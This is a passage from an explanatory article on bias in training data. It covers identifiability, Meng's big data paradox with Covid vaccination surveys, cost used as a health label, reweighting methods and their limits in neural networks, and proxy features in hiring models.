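Choosing which mistakes to risk is also a decision about values. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* connects the dispute over tools like COMPAS to an old argument in the philosophy of science, that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose a court thinks that detaining someone who would not have reoffended is four times as bad as releasing someone who does. It should then detain only people whose chance of reoffending is above 80%. If it thinks the first mistake is only twice as bad, the threshold falls to about 67%. Better data would improve the court's estimate of each person's chance of reoffending,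 but the court would still have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

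## Can the data show how it is biased?

To choose the right repair, the employer needs to know whether the records went wrong and, if so, how. Two explanations fit the table of 1,000 applicants equally well, but they require opposite corrections.

### Two explanations for one table

If the test is a perfect guide to who can do the job, all 250 people in group B who passed are suitable, and managers wrongly rejected 100 of them. If the managers' records are perfect instead, only 150 of the 250 are suitable, and the test overrates the other 100.

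| People in B who passed the test | Number | Suitable if the test is right | Suitable if the records are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as suitable | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Recorded as unsuitable | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the test is right, the employer should change 100 labels, because leaving them alone would mean rejecting 100 suitable workers. If the records are right, the employer should keep the labels and trust the test less for people in B, for whom a pass means a 60% chance of being suitable rather than 100%. Changing the labels in that case would mean accepting 100 unsuitable workers.

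A more sophisticated procedure has the same problem. Suppose it accepts $k$ of the 100 disputed people. It makes $100-k$ mistakes if the test is right and $k$ mistakes if the records are right. The table is the same in both cases, so $k$ is too, and the two numbers of mistakes always add up to 100. The procedure therefore can't guarantee fewer than 50 mistakes, and the employer could get the same guarantee by accepting any 50 of the 100.

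Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Let $\theta$ be a full description of how the world might be, and $P_\theta$ the distribution of data it would produce. A quantity $q(\theta)$ is identifiable if:

$$P_{\theta_1}=P_{\theta_2}\;\Rightarrow\;q(\theta_1)=q(\theta_2)$$

The share of group B that managers would record as suitable is identifiable, but the share that really is suitable is not, because the two explanations give different values for it and still produce the same table. A table of a million applicants with the same proportions would fit both explanations just as well. More columns may not help either. If a new column showed that all 100 disputed people went to the same college, the managers might be prejudiced against that college, or its graduates might be good at tests and bad at the job.

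Repair methods can proceed because someone chooses which explanation to use, for example by entering an error rate of 40% or zero in the formula for known label errors.

### What can settle it

The most direct solution is to get trustworthy labels for a few people. The employer could hire 20 of the 100 disputed applicants, chosen at random, and see how they do. If 15 do well, the best estimate is that 75 of the 100 would, give or take about 17, and both simple explanations are wrong. If managers instead pick the 20 they like best, the result may not apply to the other 80.

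*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) recommends collecting true labels for a subset of people when collecting them for everyone would cost too much. Even a subset too small to train a model on can help developers decide which features to include.

A second measurement of everyone can also work if its errors have a different source. A second test written by other people might work, but more ratings from the same managers would not, as the engineer's colleague in Suresh and Guttag's story found.

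When the problem is who gets into the data, random selection solves it. In the earlier example of police searches, searching pedestrians at random would have revealed the true contraband rate. But random selection has to happen while the data is being collected, and it can have drawbacks. Here, police would have had to search people whom nobody had any reason to suspect.

If none of these is possible, someone has to make an assumption, such as that the groups are equally suitable, and defend it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. They took 25,918 felony cases from one US county and trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was made in a heavily policed area. They wanted to know which model was better at predicting crime, but they had no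 data on who had really reoffended, so they simulated it.

Which model predicted crime better depended on what they assumed about people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. If those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than the others, the model without location was better. This is plausible, because it takes fewer crimes to build up the same arrest record where there are more police. If those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the model with location was better. The arrest records were identical under every assumption, so they couldn't show which model to use.

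### When a range is enough

The employer can sometimes estimate a range for the true gap between the groups without knowing which explanation is right. If everyone recorded as suitable is suitable, and everyone who failed the test is unsuitable, then between 150 and 250 of the 500 people in B are suitable. That is 30–50%, so the true gap is between 0 and 20 percentage points.

A range like this may be enough to make a decision. A new applicant from B who passes the test has a 60–100% chance of being suitable, so an employer who interviews anyone with at least a 50% chance should interview every applicant from B who passes. An employer who requires an 80% chance can't tell from the range whether to interview them.

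Ranges are also available when people are missing from the data. Suppose the data cover a fraction $f$ of a population, and a share $\hat p$ of the people covered answered yes to some question. The missing people might all have said no, or all have said yes, so the true share $p$ satisfies:

$$f\hat p\;\le\; p\;\le\; f\hat p+(1-f)$$

If the data cover 80% of the population and 70% of those people said yes, the true share of yes answers in the whole population is between 56% and 76%. If the data cover only 1%, the range is 0.7% to 99.7%. Most surveys cover far less than 1%, so their accuracy depends on whether the people who answer resemble the people who don't.

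### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the resulting error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives each person in the population a number $G$, which might be 1 for someone who is vaccinated and 0 for someone who isn't. Each person also has a number $R$, which is 1 if they are in the data and 0 if they aren't. Let $E$ be the average over the whole population, so that $E(R)$ is $f$, the fraction recorded. The average among recorded people is then $E(RG)/E(R)$, and the error is:

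$$\frac{E(RG)}{E(R)}-E(G)=\frac{E(RG)-E(R)\,E(G)}{E(R)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

The covariance on the right equals the correlation between $R$ and $G$, written $\rho$, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and that of $G$ is $\sigma$. Substituting these gives Meng's identity:

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

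Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. Data quality, $\rho$, is zero if a person's answer is unrelated to whether they are in the data. The quantity factor is zero if everyone is in the data. Difficulty, $\sigma$, is zero if everyone has the same answer, so asking one person is enough.

For example, suppose 50 of the 100 people in a village are vaccinated, and 6 of the 10 people who answer a survey are vaccinated. The survey overestimates the vaccination rate by 10 percentage points. The quantity factor is $\sqrt{0.9/0.1}=3$ and the difficulty is 0.5, so $\rho$ must be about 0.067.

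The identity is pure algebra and assumes only that the recorded answers are true. But nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the survey alone, because $R$ is 1 for everyone in it. The error is therefore not identifiable, like the number of suitable people in group B. The mathematical limits on $\rho$ are loose. For a poll of 1% of an evenly divided electorate, $\rho$ can be as high as 0.1, which allows an error of 50 percentage points.

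Random sampling keeps $\rho$ very small. In a population of $N$ people its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.00007 for the 232 million Americans who were eligible to vote in 2016. When people choose for themselves whether to answer, nothing forces $\rho$ to be that small, and even a slight correlation makes a huge sample worth very little. Meng supposed that all the polls before the 2016 presidential election had together reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, and that Trump supporters were 0.1 percentage points less likely than others to respond. That makes $\rho$ about −0.005. The size of a random sample with the same accuracy would be:

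$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times39{,}600=400$$

The value of −0.005 was realistic because Meng had estimated it by comparing a large election survey with the actual result, which was possible only after the election.

A larger dataset of lower quality can still be more accurate if it covers most of the population. Meng compares a 1% survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records are more accurate unless their $\rho$ is at least 26 times as large as the survey's.

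### Surveys of Covid vaccination

In 2021, several surveys asked US adults whether they had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine, and the official count of doses later showed how wrong the surveys were. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) uses Meng's identity to compare three of them. One recruited respondents through Facebook, the US Census Bureau ran another, and the polling company Ipsos ran the third for the news site Axios. The answers in all three were weighted to match the make-up of the adult population.

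| Survey | Responses | Main characteristics used for weighting | Error by May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a round | age, sex, state, race, education | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a week | age, gender, region, race, education, income, political party | 4.2 points |

At the end of May, the Facebook survey's vaccination estimate was 70%, while the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The official count was also flawed, but Bradley and colleagues calculated that even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey was still at least 14 points too high.

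If 70% of the answers came from vaccinated people when 53% of adults were vaccinated, a vaccinated adult was about twice as likely to answer as an unvaccinated one. With 250,000 responses a week from a population of roughly 255 million adults, about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults answered each week, compared with 6 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. (This treats the weighted answers as raw counts.) The correlation between vaccination and answering was therefore only about 0.01, but a random sample of about nine people would typically have been just as accurate as the survey. Treating the responses as a random sample would have given a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

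A larger survey would have had the same problem. If Facebook had shown the invitation to twice as many people and they had responded at the same rates, 26 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults and 12 or 13 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults would have answered. About 70% of the answers would still have come from vaccinated people, and the calculated margin of error would have been even smaller. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

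Weights failed for a similar reason. Suppose that half of all women in their thirties are vaccinated, and that the vaccinated ones are twice as likely to answer. Two-thirds of the answers from women in their thirties then come from vaccinated people. Weighting can make this age group count for more or less in the total, but the figure within the group is still two-thirds. In Meng's identity, weighting replaces $R$ with $RW$, where $W$ is a person's weight, and the error becomes:

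$$\text{error}=\rho_{RW,G}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f+CV^2}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Here $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Uneven weights increase the middle factor, so weighting reduces the error only if it reduces the correlation by more. That requires weighting by characteristics that explain why vaccinated people answer more often. The Facebook survey's weights left out race and education, which may explain part of its error. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by both, and its estimate was still off by 14 percentage points.

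The Ipsos survey did better largely because of how Ipsos recruits respondents. It builds a standing panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it gives internet access to people who lack it. The survey's small size was not itself an advantage, and Bradley and colleagues note that some other small polls were also inaccurate.

In a reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), researchers who worked on the Facebook survey objected that Meng's identity deals only with estimates of an average and leaves out false or mistaken answers. They said the survey had other purposes, such as tracking changes over time, and had served them well. If a survey is always 10 points too high, comparing one month with another cancels the error, but the error doesn't always stay the same. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys of Covid vaccination with a benchmark. Among surveys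 that began before July 2021, the median error was 2.6 points, and most estimates were too low. Later surveys were less accurate, and across all 34 the errors ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) found the same pattern in India as in the United States. An online survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 people overestimated it by 14%. As in the other countries, the researchers could measure these errors only because the government had counted the doses.

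### Cost as a label for health

Labels can be as misleading as samples, and an independent measure can expose that error too. US hospitals use commercial programs to identify patients who need extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these programs using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for extra care.

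The developers had trained the program to predict a patient's costs in the following year, reasoning that sicker people cost more. Measured by cost, it treated the groups almost equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But these figures also have two explanations. Black and white patients who cost the same might be equally ill, or Black patients might receive less care for the same illness, in which case a Black patient is sicker than a white patient who costs the same.

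Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the program's scores with patients' health because the hospital's records included diagnoses and test results. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Because the program predicted costs accurately, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

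The number of conditions is an imperfect measure too, because it counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so more of their illnesses may well have gone undiagnosed. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one.

In a simulation, the study's researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result shows how large the disparity was, but a program couldn't make these swaps, because they relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted.

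To see what a different label would achieve, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and features. They tested each one on patients they had held back from training:

| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
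| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company trained the program on a label that combined health and cost, without changing the features or training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

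Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias is fixable, and in this case they are clearly right. But they had advantages that most people who audit such programs lack. They knew what the program was trained to predict, and they had its scores, its inputs and the patients' race, which the program did not use. Most importantly, the hospital already had a better measure of the same patients' health. They also had to judge that extra care should go to the sickest patients rather than the most expensive ones. The manufacturer's original choice to predict cost was reasonable if the aim was to save money, which was one of the hospital's aims.

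*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a label despite its bias, because hospitals measure cost reliably and it predicts the use of care well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that tries to automate the choice of label by comparing several recorded outcomes across racial groups. In the health-cost data, AEquity needed only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased outcome. It still needs the records to include a better outcome, so if the hospital had recorded only total cost, AEquity would have had nothing to compare it with.

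Even with cost as the only label, developers can reduce the bias if they understand how it arises. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a version of the same data to train two models to predict cost. One used everything available, and the other left out past costs and demographic details such as age, sex and race. The second model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. The researchers had expected this, because past costs reflect access to care as well as illness, but they could confirm it only because the data also recorded who became ill.

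## Does reweighting change what a model learns?

A simple model has to make some mistakes on its training data, and reweighting influences which people it gets wrong. A large neural network may make no mistakes on its training data, and then the weights can have almost no effect.

### Weights that even out the groups

Kamiran and Calders (2011) described a widely used set of weights in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They begin with a version of "garbage in, garbage out", writing that "if the training data are incorrect, poor models will result", and then set out several ways to change such data to get a fairer model.

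The method sorts the records into cells, one for each combination of group and label. If group and label were unrelated, a cell's share of the data would be the group's share multiplied by the label's share. Each record's weight is that expected share divided by the share its cell really has:

$$W(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\;Y=y)}$$

In the employer's table, half of the applicants belong to group B and 40% of all applicants are recorded as "suitable". If the label were independent of group, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all applicants would be in B and recorded as suitable. The actual share is 15%, so each of these applicants gets a weight of 20/15, or about 1.33.

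| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suitable | 250 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Group A, unsuitable | 250 | 1.20 | 300 |
| Group B, suitable | 150 | 1.33 | 200 |
| Group B, unsuitable | 350 | 0.86 | 300 |

Both groups now count as 40% suitable, so the weighted data satisfy demographic parity. But suppose a model uses the group and the test result to estimate each applicant's chance of being suitable. For someone in B who passed the test, the weighted records give:

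$$\frac{150\times1.33}{150\times1.33+100\times0.86}=\frac{200}{286}=70\%$$

The unweighted records gave 60%. For someone in A who passed, the estimate is 100% with or without the weights, because everyone in A who passed the test was marked suitable. So two applicants with the same test result still get very different scores.

This happens because the weights depend only on group and label, so they can change how much a cell counts but not who is in it. Of the 350 people in B marked unsuitable, 100 passed the test, while none of the 250 in A did, and the weights don't change that difference. Reweighting produces parity partly by changing how many people seem to have passed. Half of each group really passed, but in the weighted data it is 40% of A and 57% of B. The two groups then have equal rates of being marked suitable because B has a larger share of passers, each with a 70% chance of being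 marked suitable, while A has a smaller share, each with a 100% chance.

Liang, Hsieh and Lee criticise the method for looking only at sensitive attributes, and propose weights that also depend on the other features. In the employer's table, though, passers in both groups would get the same estimate only if the 100 disputed people in B had zero weight, because A has no passers marked unsuitable whose weight could be raised. Ignoring those 100 people amounts to deciding that the managers were wrong about them.

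Relabelling can do better by the standard of equal treatment. Kamiran and Calders also describe a method that switches equal numbers of labels in each direction, starting with the borderline cases. Here it would have the same result as CausalPre, giving passers in both groups an 80% chance but changing 50 labels in A.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They used US census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Reweighting made predictions for men and women more equal, but it gave a worse balance of accuracy and parity than either relabelling records or duplicating and dropping borderline ones. Both of those methods use the other features to choose which records to change. With one kind of model, duplicating and dropping borderline records cut the gap between predictions for men and women from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from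 86.1% to 84.3%.

Raising an estimate from 60% to 70% changes the employer's decision only if the cut-off for an interview lies between the two. With a cut-off of 50%, B's passers would be interviewed under either estimate, and with a cut-off of 80% they would be turned away under both. The new estimate would be correct only if 25 of the 100 disputed people were suitable, and the table gives no evidence for that number. The weights here come from the biased records and an assumption that the groups should look the same, whereas the weights that corrected UK Biobank came from a census.

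### Who pays when the groups really differ

Weighting a group's records multiplies everyone's odds in that group by the same factor:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{W(g,+)}{W(g,-)}$$

In B the factor is 1.33/0.86, or about 1.56, which turns odds of 3 to 2 into 7 to 3. The factor is above 1 for any group with a below-average rate of positive labels and below 1 for any group with an above-average one. The weights therefore move every group's rate towards the overall rate. This helps if the rates differ only because of bad records, but does harm if the difference is real.

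In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the harm reweighting does. They simulated a medical condition that affected 10% of people in one group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% in the other. The second group made up either a fifth or half of the population, which gave six scenarios. For each scenario, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people, with no errors in the labels. They then trained six kinds of model with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, and tested them on people they had held back from training.

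The weights improved the usual measures of fairness. When the groups' true rates differed, the weights roughly halved the gap in positive predictions. The gap in miss rates (the share of people with the condition whom the model fails to flag) also shrank. But when the smaller group was the one with the 13.5% rate, roughly three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more of that group's cases, and only a quarter from catching more cases in the other group. The smaller group's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members.

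Reweighting harms a small group more because the overall rate is mostly the large group's rate, so the small group's rate has to move further to match it. In this condition the overall rate was 10.7%, and the weights multiplied the small group's odds by about 0.77. A patient's estimated risk of 55% dropped to 48%, below the 50% needed for an alert. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 points.

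Those figures are for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The increase for a small group with a higher rate ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points across the six kinds of model, which included a small neural network. One of the six, a decision tree, had almost equal miss rates before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 points afterwards. Reweighting never changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

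The results assume accurate labels, and Ionescu and colleagues say the conclusion can reverse without them. Their example is postpartum depression. Women from ethnic and racial minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened or treated for it, so records may undercount their cases. A group with a higher true rate could then appear to have a lower one, and the same weights would raise its predicted risk and partly correct the undercount. The formula is the same whether or not the labels are accurate, so telling which case applies requires knowing how doctors made the diagnoses.

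This is a good reply to anyone who takes the simulation as a case against reweighting in general, but it doesn't justify applying the weights by default. Ionescu and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rates before and after reweighting. They also suggest that separate cut-offs for each group might equalise miss rates more directly, though they didn't test that. Their models had each person's group as an input, and no other feature carried information about it. In hospitals, developers often remove race from the inputs but leave its proxies, so the effects of reweighting may differ there.

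### How weights fade in a neural network

A weight multiplies one example's contribution to the total loss. If the model already fits an example almost perfectly, that example's loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by ten barely changes the total.

This can't happen with the employer's table if the only inputs are group and test result. The 250 passers in B have identical inputs but two different labels, so the model can't fit them all. If the employer adds each applicant's full CV, no two applicants have the same inputs, and a large network can memorise which 100 the managers rejected, leaving no errors for reweighting to redistribute.

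A small example shows how the effect fades. Suppose a model has to separate one negative example at −1 from one positive example at +1, and the positive one counts $k$ times as much. The model calculates a score $ax+b$ and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Once it has both examples comfortably right, the loss is approximately:

$$e^{-(a-b)}+k\,e^{-(a+b)}$$

For a given slope $a$, the loss is smallest when $b=\tfrac12\ln k$, which puts the boundary between negative and positive at:

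$$x=-\frac{\ln k}{2a}$$

With a weight of 100 and a slope of 5, the boundary is at −0.46, well into the negative side. With a slope of 50, it is at −0.046. A steeper slope always lowers the loss on examples that the model already classifies correctly, so training keeps increasing the slope $a$, and the boundary moves back towards the midpoint, where it would have been without any weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same drift in real networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with weights that made one animal count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network classified as dogs, but the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights ended up agreeing on 82% of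 test pictures, close to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The 82% compares majority votes of nine networks, which probably raises it a little.) Flipping 5% of the labels didn't bring the effect back, because the networks memorised the wrong labels too.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later provided a mathematical account of why this happens.

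Many developers stop training long before the effect of weighting disappears. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually trained BERT for three or four passes on a task like this, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Penalizing large numbers inside the model also preserves some of the effect, since it stops the slope from growing. But the strength of the weighting then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, neither of which is related to how biased the data are.

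Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. An ordinary network classified 94.8% of new pictures correctly, but only 41.1% of those in the group it did worst on. When they instead concentrated training on whichever group currently had the highest loss, the worst group's accuracy stayed at 41.1%, because the network already fitted every group's training pictures.

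When they limited how closely the networks could fit the data, both that method and ordinary reweighting worked. Reweighting raised the worst group's accuracy from 47.8% to 83.3% and lowered average accuracy by 2 points. But on a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, it slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy, from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training focused on a rare group and made the results for other groups worse.

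### Dropping data can work where weights fail

Making a network larger usually improves its average accuracy, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that it can greatly increase errors on the group the network handles worst. On the celebrity photographs, with the groups weighted to count equally, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. As they made the network wider, that figure rose to more than 60%.

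They then removed pictures at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on the remaining pictures misclassified only 15.1% of the worst group, and its average error was about the same as the small network's. It is surprising that removing pictures worked and weighting them did not, since both methods balance the groups.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest this happens because large networks tend to learn whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise. Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in 1,000 photographs, where the background matches the bird in 950 and the bird itself is hard to make out in one out of ten. A network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 exceptions, and one that relies on the bird has to memorise 100, so the network would learn the background rule. Reweighting the photographs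 doesn't change those numbers, but removing 900 of the matching ones does. The background rule still leaves 50 photographs to memorise, while the bird rule now leaves about 10, so the network would learn the bird rule instead.

Discarding 96.6% of the data changed which of two available patterns the network learned, even though discarding data can't add information. The method requires knowing which group each picture belongs to and having enough pictures in the smallest group to train on.

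In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues reported an alternative that requires less training. A network of this kind turns a picture into a representation, and its last layer adds up the numbers in that representation to reach a decision. They found that networks trained in the ordinary way on biased pictures often represented the bird as well as the background, but that the last layer relied too much on the background. Retraining only the last layer on a small, balanced set of pictures was often enough to correct this. So a network can learn the right feature from biased data and still make biased decisions, in which case correcting them takes far less balanced data than training a new network. Retraining the last layer can't add a feature the network never learned.

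### Newer ways to choose and use weights

Recent work has looked for better weights than a formula provides. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights and trains a model with each. It then keeps the sets that give the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats the process for 50 generations.

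They compared the evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders's weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets. The evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 datasets when the aims were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the aims were accuracy and similar miss rates across groups. Across all the datasets, Kamiran and Calders's weights were not clearly better than equal weights on either measure of fairness.

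The comparison somewhat favoured the evolved weights. Methods scored higher if they offered a wider range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. The genetic algorithm tried 1,000 different sets of weights, while each alternative retrained the same model 1,000 times with different random starts. All the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the results provide little evidence about large neural networks.

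Saini and colleagues also explain that parity may be too easy a target, because a model can move closer to it without making anyone better off. In their example, a model accepts three of four people in one group and neither of the two people in another. After reweighting, it accepts only one of the four and still neither of the two. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and accuracy doesn't change.

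The evolved weights still depend only on group and label, so they have the same limitation the employer faced. For example, they could raise the estimate for B's passers to 90%, but only by making 72% of group B count as suitable.

In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead give each record its own weight. They estimate how a trained model's errors on each group would change if a record counted for less, then reduce the weights of records that widen the gap between groups. On seven datasets, this reduced four measures of unfairness by about half on average. They tested the method mainly on logistic regression but say it also performs well on neural networks. Three of the four measures compare predictions with the recorded labels, so improvements on those three are reliable only if the labels are accurate.

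Weighting examples can also help to find a fairer model inside a biased one. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Finding Unbiased Subnetworks in Vanilla Models*, took networks that had already learned a bias, froze all their numbers, and searched for parts to switch off. In one test, 99% of the training pictures of each handwritten digit had the same background colour, and the full network was right about 88.9% of digits when the colours no longer matched. Switching off parts of the network raised this to 91.9% when all training pictures counted equally in the search, and to 96.0% when pictures with unexpected colours counted more. The weighting probably worked because a search that can only switch parts off has much less freedom to memorise examples than ordinary training.

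The method has limits. When 99.5% of the training pictures in a harder task shared the bias, the smaller network did no better than the original. When digits had two misleading colours, accuracy on digits that matched neither colour rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%. On a test of recognising toxic comments, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 59.6% to 80.4% when the researchers used separate validation data to choose among the smaller networks, but only to 67.9% when they did not.

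### Testing one model

A developer can check whether weights have changed a particular model by training it several times with them and several times without, then comparing each group's miss and false alarm rates on new examples. Several runs are necessary because two networks that differ only in their starting random numbers can disagree about a fifth of the examples. A training loss close to zero for every group is an early warning that the weights have probably stopped having any effect.

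To tell whether the change is an improvement, the developer needs test labels that are more trustworthy than the training labels. Suppose the employer interviews anyone with at least a 65% chance of being suitable. Without weights, the model rejects all 250 people in B who passed the test, and with Kamiran and Calders's weights it selects them all for interview. If the 150 marked suitable really are suitable, inviting the whole group meets the employer's standard only if at least 13 of the 100 disputed people could do the job. Trying out a random sample of those 100 could show whether that is likely.

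## Does removing a feature remove the information?

The simplest way to stop a model from using a feature is to delete its column. This works if the feature can't be predicted from the remaining data. Most real data, however, contain proxies from which a model can infer the feature. Researchers have therefore developed methods that also alter the remaining data, but each method blocks only some ways of recovering the feature.

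### Deleting the column

In the employer's table, a model that uses the group and the test result predicts a 100% chance of being suitable for passers in A and a 60% chance for passers in B. Without the group column, the model can't distinguish between them, so it predicts 80% for all of them, the rate for passers in both groups combined, and the 40-percentage-point gap disappears.

Suppose the records also contain a postcode. Applicants live in two districts, with 90% of group A in the north and 90% of group B in the south. Within each group, where people live is unrelated to their test results or the managers' decisions.

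| Passers living in | Group A | Group B | Recorded as suitable | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 225 | 25 | 225 + 15 = 240 | 240/250 = 96% |
| South | 25 | 225 | 25 + 135 = 160 | 160/250 = 64% |

The model now uses the postcode because it indicates the group. A's passers get an average of 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 64% = 92.8%, and B's get 67.2%. The gap is 25.6 points, so most of it has returned. An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 75% chance would interview 90% of A's passers and 10% of B's.

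Deleting the postcode as well could still leave the information in the data, because a model can combine several weak proxies. Suppose five other features each match the group 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the five then matches it 83.7% of the time, although none of them looks like a strong proxy alone.

In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been working since 2014 on an experimental program that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team used ten years of CVs, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the program did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the program to treat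 those terms as neutral, but the program also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would have thought to list as proxies for gender.

Amazon abandoned its AI-based hiring program by early 2017 because the company could not ensure that the program would not learn other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Reuters also reported that, apart from the bias, the program's results were almost random.

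### Giving every group the same distribution

A developer can alter proxies, rather than delete them, until they no longer indicate the group. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) began by measuring how well the other features predict the group. They used the balanced error rate, which is the average of a predictor's error rates in the two groups. Guessing the group by coin toss gives a balanced error rate of 50%, and guessing from the postcode in the example gives 10%.

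They connected this measure to the 80% rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It treats a selection process as suspect if it selects people from one group at no more than 80% of the rate for another. Suppose a process is exactly at that limit, selecting a share $\beta$ of group B and $1.25\beta$ of group A. Someone could use its decisions to guess the group, answering "A" for everyone selected and "B" for everyone rejected. These guesses are wrong for $1-1.25\beta$ of A and $\beta$ of B, so the balanced error is:

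$$\frac{(1-1.25\beta)+\beta}{2}=\frac12-\frac{\beta}{8}$$

If no predictor of the group can achieve a balanced error this low, no process that uses the same data and selects a share $\beta$ of B can break the rule. The managers marked 30% of B as suitable, so the limit is 46.25%. Guessing the group from their marks has a balanced error of 40%, which is below the limit, and the managers broke the rule because B's rate was only 60% of A's.

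To repair a feature, Feldman and colleagues replace each value with the value at the same rank in a common distribution:

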